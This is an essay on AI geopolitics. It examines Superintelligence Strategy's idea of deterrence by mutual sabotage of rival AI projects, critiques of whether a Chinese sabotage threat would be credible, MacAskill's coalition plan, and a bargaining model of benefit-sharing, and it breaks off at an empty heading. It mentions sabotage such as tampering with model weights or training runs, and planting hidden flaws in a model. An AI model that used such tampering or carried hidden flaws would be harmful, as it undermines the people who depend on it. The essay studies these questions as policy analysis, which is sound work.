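# Superintelligence Strategy, sabotage threats and the case for offering China a share of AGI's benefits

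## What Superintelligence Strategy proposes, and what a promise of benefits would be

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which no great power tries to dominate the world through artificial intelligence, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term, which echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Instead of relying on threats, other writers on AI policy want the countries that build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to promise the rest of the world a share of the gains. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Both approaches have to work on China, which is the most likely rival to an American project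 and which Washington would probably not accept as a founding partner.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. At the time, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, Schmidt had previously run Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The strategy has three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant to restrain the superpowers. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track high-end chips and guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), and developers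 would build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness covers military use of AI, domestic chip factories in case China invades Taiwan, legal rules for AI agents, and policies to soften the effects of automation.

China falls mainly under the first part. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks explained that the chip controls mostly target rogue states and terrorists, and that denying chips to powerful states is "worth considering" but was not the focus. The authors call their approach a multipolar strategy, in which China would keep building advanced AI within limits that the threat of sabotage enforces on both sides.

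### The deterrence argument

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state's rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival could gain a strategic monopoly, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on everyone else. Superweapons are the most obvious route. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention advanced missile defenses, new kinds of drones and devastating cyberweapons, and they think a sole possessor of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They put more weight on speed than on any single weapon, arguing that the leader could design and field one breakthrough after another faster than its rivals could respond.

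The rival may also lose control of its AI, which would endanger every state, including the rival's allies. An observing state therefore has reason to intervene whether or not the rival keeps control, and it can decide to do so without settling how hard superintelligence would be to control. The rival's good intentions would not reassure it much either. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This premise is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm other states by promising to share benefits, since that promise is also an assurance about future conduct.

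Superintelligence Strategy predicts that both dangers will peak during an intelligence recursion, its term for fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that nobody can close, while human oversight shrinks to a minimum. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves rivals time to act. They treat recursion as the clearest red line, the activity that would most plainly justify sabotage.

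Deterrence requires means as well as motive, so the argument also depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could harden its project, but that would take time and money from its research, and it might fall behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that states with both the motive and the means to stop a bid for monopoly will do so, and that a government that foresees this has little reason to begin one. Others dispute that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed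 proposal on the problem and rejects it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the means of sabotage as a ladder:

1. Espionage, by which intelligence agencies learn what a rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with model weights or training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for instance on a datacenter's cooling systems or on the power plants that feed it.
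4. Physical strikes on datacenters.
5. Wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks". Threatening one only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. A maiming attack comes first and is preventive, and they liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that the threat can therefore work even when nobody can identify the saboteur. A government that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back, no matter who would sabotage it.

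Superintelligence Strategy predicts that states will threaten and carry out sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine, because racing for superintelligence gives them cause. It also recommends ways to keep the resulting standoff from turning into war. States should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that a government can recognize a small act of sabotage as a warning. They should build datacenters far from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to start a broader conflict. They should also allow inspections of their datacenters and eventually accept jointly held off-switches. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets. He also suggests that a state could use its ability to sabotage a project as leverage to obtain such inspections. The simplest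 version of MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja add that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their strategy with several others, including leaving AI developers alone. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because a state that stops can't be sure its rivals have stopped too. Hendrycks and Khoja later argued that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt until someone can detect and prevent violations, and that governments won't hurry to build the means to do so without a strong reason, which deterrence is supposed to provide.

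Superintelligence Strategy objects to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which it classes as a monopoly strategy, because rivals would wreck it. Hendrycks argues that other states could easily find and target the datacenters. He adds that American laboratories employ many people who come from rival countries or have relatives there, and that the government would refuse security clearances to many of their colleagues. In his view, protecting the project's secrets from a superpower would take so much time and money that American AI would become less competitive, even without the added cost of defending the buildings.

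Superintelligence Strategy is little more favorable to an international consortium, which it treats as a less-cited variant of the monopoly strategy. Its examples are a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority. Calling a consortium a monopoly makes sense from the viewpoint of a country outside it. If ten countries together acquire the power to impose their will on everyone else, an eleventh is about as exposed as it would be to one country acting alone, and it has much the same reason to sabotage the project. The label fits less well if every state capable of serious sabotage belongs to the consortium. The risk of sabotage to a coalition project therefore depends heavily on whether China is a member and, if it isn't, on what it gets in return for staying out.

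### Where sharing enters the paper

Sharing the benefits comes up late in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The authors do not intend the standoff to last decades. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "some years", until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify better. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a détente between the powers, followed by an intelligence recursion after all, this time slow and under multilateral supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

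Superintelligence Strategy does not propose that the leading state promise others a share on its own initiative. In its account, states bargain over the gains as part of a joint process, after deterrence has ended each side's hope of reaching superintelligence alone. By then China would be helping to supervise the recursion and, presumably, could still disrupt it, so it would not be relying on American generosity. The paper gives little detail on what the parties would share or in what proportions. Terms of that kind come from people whose proposals start from the coalition.

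### Kinds of benefit, and how power differs

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a 2025 report from the research group GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort proposals for benefit-sharing into three kinds. States or companies can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and expertise. They can share access to finished systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. Or they can share the financial proceeds, perhaps through a fund that holds stock in AI companies and pays dividends abroad.

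Much of the interest in such schemes comes from concern for poorer countries, but Clare and colleagues also list strategic motives. A leading state might make access conditional on safety standards, or use sharing to make "losing" an AI race seem less bad, so that others feel less pressure to take risks. They caution that markets may spread the benefits anyway, in which case a promise adds little, and that competition between the US and China gives each government reason to be selective about what it shares and with whom.

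Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power-sharing shifts it, either by giving the recipient a say or a veto over how the builders develop and use the AI, or by handing over something like the model weights, which the recipient could run without anyone's permission. The line between the two is blurred. A modest annual payment is plainly a benefit, but a large, irrevocable stake would make the recipient stronger in its own right. It also matters how easily the giver can withdraw what it shares. A state can usually keep cash it has already received, but if it uses an AI system over the internet, the operator can end its access by closing the account.

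### MacAskill's coalition offer

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the most concrete offer in January 2026, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the US-led international project that set up the first global communications satellite network. The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. One stated aim is at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

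The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares per country and half by population. Companies and further countries could buy the remaining 23% in stages. What a country gets depends on how it stands toward the project:

| Position | What the country accepts | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
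| Founding member | Invests in the project and does no frontier training outside it without approval | Equity and votes, access to datacenter kill switches, a part of the encrypted model weights |
| Other member | Buys equity and accepts the same limits on training | Profits and votes in proportion to its equity, the right to buy frontier chips |
| Non-member in good standing | Stops frontier training and refrains from cyberattacks and other aggression against members | A part of the reserved 10%, cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products, a pledge that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty |
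| Country not in good standing | Nothing | No AI-related trade with the project's members |

API access means sending requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. The draft treaty limits training to 10^27 floating-point operations, the total arithmetic used to train a model, though the project could revise the figure. Members could exceed the limit with approval, under oversight to verify that the new model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. This restriction is close to the red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but MAIM would deter every state from a unilateral recursion, while MacAskill wants everyone else to hold back so that the coalition can build superintelligence itself.

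China is not among the founders, because MacAskill presumes that the US would refuse. He encourages it to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. If China stayed out but stopped frontier training, it would receive a share of the reserved equity. China has about 17% of the world's population, so its share would be only roughly 0.9% of the project if every country qualified. That would not give it a seat on the board of governors, which MacAskill restricts to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

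Joining would give China votes, but they could rarely change an outcome. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, which the US holds by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI or when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US and the other founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the threshold, so when united they can outvote everyone else, even if China bought every share on sale. China's votes would matter only if the founders disagreed. Forethought acknowledges this in its introduction to the series, which describes the core idea as giving non-US countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. The kill switches and the divided weights do share real power, but only among the founders, to protect against an American takeover of the project.

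As a non-member, China would therefore receive financial and access benefits and a pledge about its sovereignty, but almost no power. MacAskill thinks offering even this much is fairer, but his main reason is strategic: outsiders who gain from the project have less cause to steal its models, race against it or resort to brinkmanship. He also mentions that some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on datacenters if the US went ahead alone, which might push it toward a coalition. He adds that such threats might not need to be very credible, since the US would have to give up so little to join one.

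That reasoning applies to an American government choosing between a solo project and a coalition. China would be considering a coalition in which the US still makes most of the decisions. To be in good standing, it would have to give up its own frontier training and its freedom to attack the project, and it might also doubt the promises made in exchange. A two-thirds vote of the project decides which countries are in good standing, and a country that loses that standing loses the equity, the access and the sovereignty pledge together.

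## Would China's threat to sabotage an American project be credible?

What the US or a coalition would have to offer China depends partly on how much damage China is able and willing to do to a project it fears. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, splits the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction into three premises and estimates the probability of each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity, Delaney treats the US as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it has no other way to compete in AI.

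| Premise | Delaney's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI development | about 60% | 42% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | 25% |

Delaney describes the final figure as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. The six-month threshold comes from his sabotage premise, which he counts as true only if attacks delay American AI by that much. Read strictly, his numbers imply a 42% chance of an attack that causes such a delay and a 25% chance that the US also gives way.

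Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, though he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to hit back hard. His calculation leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the US foresees an attack and never races, so China has nothing to sabotage. The probabilities are one analyst's judgment and don't come from a model or survey. But Delaney had earlier co-written a criticism of MAIM, so he is unlikely to be inflating its chances. He doesn't identify any one premise as the weak one. He thinks each is somewhat more likely than not, but the conclusion is still unlikely because it requires all of them to hold.

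### Would China expect to be disempowered?

Delaney uses near-total disempowerment to mean that the Communist Party has lost power entirely or that China is no longer a great power. China would expect this only if AI progress were fast enough to give the US a decisive lead, but not so fast that China failed to notice in time. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

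In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the American lead would become so large. China was then only about six months behind, and AI had advanced gradually enough to adapt to. If China did fall much further behind, it could probably steal the weights of an American model. It could also harden its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible deterrent without leading in AI.

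Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that today's gap is a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence recursion. This is a good answer to the point about six months, because if automated research made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A commenter who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article accepted the other half of the point, that neither side would have much reason to attack if both could be confident that the gap would stay small throughout the recursion.

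The nuclear objection is harder to answer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from nuclear vulnerability. An attacker would have to disable nearly every warhead at once, in an untested operation, against a defender who can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks. Even a far richer and better-armed America could not safely invade China, and China could respond to coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a good deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. She cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may make an enemy's weapons harder to find by improving military deception. Hendrycks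 and Khoja do not explain how a superintelligence would overcome these obstacles.

The argument can survive this objection, because the decision to sabotage depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume as Fearon, points out that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers, but still list preventive war among the dangers of racing.

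The evidence about Chinese beliefs is thin, and most of it counts against the premise. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, by most reports, Chinese experts viewed the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Perhaps they are, but China's leaders would also have to be convinced before they attacked the US.

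China appears to be only months behind the United States in AI models but much further behind in computing power. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models with downloadable weights, so the gap between these open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of China's lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions, against 4 to 6 months on public ones. In computing, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, as Huawei in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia would by then get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would leave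 Huawei's output at roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei's datacenter in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028.

China's published models are only some months behind American ones, so it can reasonably hope to keep up, which weakens the premise. But China also has much less computing power, which strengthens the premise. Automated researchers run on chips, so China could run far fewer of them even if it stole the best American model. Once AI systems began building their own successors, computing power would probably matter more than the few months between published models.

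### Would China attack?

A frightened China would still have to decide what to attack, when, and with what. Delaney's list of possible actions ranges from cyberattacks to missile strikes and a high-altitude nuclear burst that would wreck electronics across the US. It also includes hiring American criminals to cut cables and assassinating leading researchers. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the more severe actions.

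David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examines the problem of when to attack. Writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he checks the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state also needs credible capability and credible will to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must exceed what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

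Abecassis considers the red line the main weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues draw it at fully automated AI research, which he thinks is about the last point at which anyone could react, because recursive self-improvement might then move too fast for a rival to identify and interrupt. Each new model also speeds up research a little more, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier line would be hard for a foreign government to judge from a distance, because training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, and developers can extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee.

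Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could clarify their limits through dialogue, and if talk failed, a small act of sabotage would show that a project had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to last long enough for rivals to act, and they suggest that inspections could let states set earlier red lines with wider margins.

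A vague line can deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who have to guess how far they can intrude before a NATO country shoots them down. But everyone can see a blackout or an intruding jet, while a recursion inside a datacenter may look much like ordinary work. Keeping the limit vague doesn't help China find out whether an American company has passed it. The reply on speed also rests on forecasts, and if they are wrong, the threat fails in the case China would fear most.

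The power grid example also weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI. If vague threats of nuclear retaliation have protected the grid, they might protect datacenters too, at least from the more destructive cyberattacks.

Jason Ross Arnold examines the monitoring problem at more length in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and datacenters are comparatively easy to track, but progress also depends on new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data. Senior American officials said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although the US had watched Chinese AI for years. Arnold adds that breakthroughs may come faster than intelligence agencies can report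 them, and that the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying is itself provocative, because a state that learns how close its rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

Arnold fears that a state might mistake a harmless stockpile of chips for a bid for dominance and attack, or overlook a real bid. Awareness of both dangers could start a spiral in which each side considers striking first because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but the signs of a recursion would still be hard to read.

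Arnold himself thinks China would find it easier to monitor American projects than the US would to monitor Chinese ones, because security at Western laboratories is so lax and an open society puts more limits on domestic counterintelligence. The difficulty of monitoring is therefore a weaker objection to a Chinese threat against an American project than to an American threat against a Chinese one.

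Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this problem directly, but their reply suggests a way out. A state could begin with ordinary espionage, and if its rival hardened its project and refused all transparency, it could treat the refusal as evidence of hostile intent. Deterrence could then start without inspections, but the state would be more likely to misjudge its rival, since companies and governments have many innocent reasons to keep secrets.

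Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of an attack and a near-certain ability to retaliate, and argue that they are absent or doubtful under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that maiming attacks are preventive, and here that reply succeeds, because China would be disabling a project it could already locate and would have no attacker to identify. Anonymity even helps a saboteur. Mueller thinks that threats of retaliation may do little to deter a state that expects its attack to stay hidden.

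Hidden attacks have two drawbacks, however. Mueller notes that an attack small enough to conceal may also do less damage. The second drawback is that an anonymous attack makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to serve as a warning that the US has crossed a line, but the US could not recognize an outage as a Chinese demand unless it at least suspected China of causing it. China would therefore have to give up some of its anonymity to bargain.

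It is uncertain whether covert sabotage could cause even a six-month delay. Abecassis points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether a state could keep repeating such attacks, and notes that governments may be too slow to develop the methods.

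Overt attacks could do more damage, but the risk of war makes them less credible. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in a March 2025 RAND commentary that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr recounts that they also warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, on a "hair-trigger". Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this better describes a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defense. They added that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. These arguments may affect how China would justify an attack, but they don't give it the means to destroy hundreds of targets or make American retaliation less likely. Delaney also doubts that Chinese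 doctrine would necessarily change in time.

China might also prefer to let the Americans go first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China steals the results of American research and counts on being better at putting them to use. Sabotage would then damage the work that China hoped to copy. Following becomes less attractive as the computing gap grows, because using a stolen model on a large scale also takes chips.

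### Would the US back down?

Delaney thinks that a determined China could do real damage without using nuclear weapons, and that the US would much rather avoid a major war. American voters do not make dominating the world through AI a high priority. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American restraint. An American president could then present a joint slowdown as a response to safety concerns, which would be easier than admitting to having given in to China.

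On the other side, hawks might win the argument in Washington, or the US might dismiss the threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little effect. The government would also not be the only one deciding, because private companies build American AI and, as Lonergan notes, their interests may differ from the state's. Abecassis suggests that officials might let the companies continue for fear of ruining any chance the country had of winning.

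Abecassis mainly argues that sabotage is too small a penalty if it only delays a project, because the US would lose far less from the delay than it hopes to gain from dominance. To outweigh that gain, China would have to threaten things beyond the AI industry, which would be much more dangerous for both countries. Rehman and colleagues add that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by losing it to an attack. Abecassis allows that risk-averse leaders might still hold back if they thought a huge investment was likely to fail.

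Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to divert money and effort from research to defense, and it might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a project. But they also say that a state expecting sabotage would not pursue dominance at all costs, which does not follow from the usefulness of a delay.

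The US would have less need to yield to a threat if it had prepared for an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter attacks by making the country's AI industry resilient enough to survive them. Mazarr favors something similar, with dispersed and hidden facilities, spare capacity, and formal pledges by both powers not to attack each other's AI. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the American industry's size and diversity already make it hard to attack effectively. But he also notes that defenses must be paid for in advance and may achieve little if the attacker can find a remaining weak point. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the US might then hesitate to trust the model with military work.

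### Prediction and policy

Delaney's 25% is a forecast of what states will do, not a view on whether it would be desirable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* did not clearly separate its prediction of sabotage from its advice to build policy on it, and the commenter who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are really complaining about AI races in general. That reply is stronger if states are going to sabotage each other anyway, because it then makes little sense to blame the people who predicted the danger, and rules for managing it could only help. But Hendrycks and Khoja also give advice about choices governments could make differently, such as whether to leave their datacenters exposed. Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want the US to forgo the highest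 level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what is happening and respond with a cyberattack when it might otherwise use a missile, while someone who prefers the race should want hardened datacenters and a firm threat of retaliation.

Which of these policies is wiser depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the US. These judgments have little to do with the credibility of China's threat, and Delaney does not settle them. He recommends research on verification under either policy, because without verification each government would have reason to suspect the other of secretly trying to break out, and to try to do so first.

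## Does a credible threat make benefit promises more or less necessary?

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not say whether a state that faces a credible threat of sabotage should offer its rival a share of the gains. It mentions negotiated benefit-sharing only as part of a later project under joint supervision. Its critics have mostly asked whether the threat would work, and their arguments support both the inference that a working threat makes promises redundant and the opposite inference that it makes them unavoidable.

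### The case for "less"

If sabotage alone can stop a bid for dominance, China's safety depends on the vulnerability of American datacenters rather than on American goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a strength of their proposal, which they say only requires states to recognize the situation they are in, without lengthy treaty negotiations. A promise of money would add nothing to that protection.

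The United States would also have little to share while deterrence holds, because nobody builds superintelligence and each country keeps whatever its own permitted AI earns. A 2025 commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, and that cooperation could help both superpowers obtain transformative AI at around the same time. If China expected to get transformative AI at about the same time as the United States, it would have little use for a share of American benefits.

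This reasoning works only while both sides are content to wait. Once the US or a coalition wants to go ahead with building superintelligence, China's ability to sabotage the project gives it a veto.

### The case for "more"

A government with a veto can ask for something in return for not using it. MacAskill's plan for Forethought comes close to this argument. He wants the benefits to discourage outsiders from interfering with the project or racing against it, especially countries that could steal model weights or cut corners on safety to stay competitive. By that logic, a country's claim to benefits depends partly on how much trouble it could cause. But MacAskill does not describe Chinese sabotage as a veto, and the idea that China would give its consent in exchange for benefits is an inference.

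*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* connects sharing with the threat of conflict in two of its scenarios. In one, the US runs a national AI project and shares benefits "to placate other nations". In the other, countries hold each other back by threats of sabotage, and benefit-sharing might help them move to an agreement with verification. Both ideas appear in a long list of research questions, and the agenda develops neither.

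### What a state gains by stopping

An objection to MAIM best supports the view that a credible threat makes benefit promises more necessary. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state's loss from halting AI development is "essentially the same" as its loss from a maiming attack, because it loses the program either way. Suppose the US expects China to sabotage its project. If the US stops, it certainly won't get superintelligence. If it continues, the attack may never come, may fail, or may only cause a delay. Continuing therefore looks no worse than stopping, and possibly much better, even if China fully intends to carry out its threat.

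Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Punishment threatens losses elsewhere, such as economic sanctions, so that even a successful act would not be worthwhile. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. When credible, denial is often more stable than punishment, but against a prize as large as world dominance it has to make failure almost certain. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do that, so he thinks a rival would probably have to turn to punishment.

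The objection somewhat overstates what a state gives up by stopping. The clearest red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, not AI development in general. If the US respected that line, it would keep its datacenters and go on selling ordinary AI, whereas it could lose both to missile strikes. Covert tampering with a single training run would leave the rest of the industry intact, so the US would lose about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. The objection is therefore strongest against the milder forms of sabotage, which China is also more likely to use.

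Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the comparison. They reply that threats would still slow a state that refuses to stop. This is a partial answer, since a state might give up if defense became expensive enough, but the state would get nothing in return. They also write that deterrence can push reluctant states into "stabilizing win-win arrangements", but they don't say what each side would win. Abecassis is more explicit, and ends by recommending research into strategies that combine threats with inducements and credible assurances that benefits will be shared.

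A joint project could supply the missing reward, though this too is an inference. The US could then give up its solo bid without giving up superintelligence. It would have a smaller share of a project that China had agreed not to sabotage, and China would receive the rest as its reward.

### A bargaining example

An invented example shows how the strength of the threat affects the size of China's share of the benefits. It follows a standard model in political science, in which fighting destroys value, so some division of the prize leaves both sides better off than fighting.

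Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to whoever keeps it. If the US builds it alone, China can attack the project and try to take the superintelligence for itself. The attack succeeds with probability p, and China loses 20 either way, in resources or through American retaliation. On average, sabotage is worth 100p − 20 to China, and going alone is worth 100(1 − p) to the US if China attacks. Alternatively, the two could agree that China leaves the project alone and receives a share. China should accept any share above 100p − 20. The US should be willing to give up as much as 100p, because that is what it expects to lose from an attack.

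| Chance that sabotage succeeds (p) | Value of attacking, for China | Value of going alone under attack, for the US | Shares for China that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 90 | No payment needed |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 | No payment needed |
| 0.3 | 10 | 70 | 10 to 30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |

When p is 0.2 or less, an attack would not repay its cost, so the US can go ahead without paying anything. Above that point, a stronger threat raises the price of China's consent. The range of acceptable shares stays 20 wide, which is the cost of the attack that the deal avoids. (The probability p is the chance that an attack works once China launches it, so it is not comparable to Delaney's 25%, which covers the whole chain of events.)

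In the example, the roughly 0.9% of equity that MacAskill's plan would give China is enough only if p is below about 0.21, that is, if China poses hardly any threat. The plan's other benefits may be worth more to China than the equity.

The US could also try to lower the minimum share China would accept. If better defenses cut p from 0.6 to 0.3, that share would fall from 40 to 10. It would also fall to 10 if p stayed at 0.6 but the US threatened retaliation that raised China's loss from attacking from 20 to 50. Defense and retaliation are therefore substitutes for sharing, and a government that distrusts China may prefer them. But Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening a project in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. China would have good reason to see it that way, because it would lose both its protection and its bargaining power.

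### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that successful sabotage gives China the prize, but it would more likely restore the stalemate. If a stalemate is worth 50 to each side, attacking is worth only 50p − 20 to China. China then has no reason to attack unless p exceeds 0.4, and at p = 0.6 it would settle for 10 instead of 40.

More seriously, the example treats an American victory as having zero value for China, when Chinese leaders might regard it as a disaster. Suppose American dominance would do China 100 units of harm, which no payment would reduce. At p = 0.3, China would then need a share of at least 40 to prefer a deal to an attack, but the US would still offer no more than 30, so no purely financial deal is possible. The two sides could agree only if the project left China less exposed to American power, for instance by giving China a veto over military uses. If states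 fear a rival's superintelligence as much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a credible threat mainly increases the need to share power, for which money is a poor substitute.

The parties cannot divide the risk of losing control of the AI either. China would bear that risk whatever its share of the benefits, and a large share might make it less willing to stop a reckless project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the US and China might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons even if they credibly renounced trying to dominate each other.

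The two governments may also disagree about p. If China thinks its sabotage has a 60% chance of success and the US thinks 30%, China will demand at least 40 and the US will offer at most 30, although a deal would be possible if they agreed on either figure. China could not easily prove its estimate right, because showing the Americans a hidden weakness would let them repair it.

### When the coalition makes the threat

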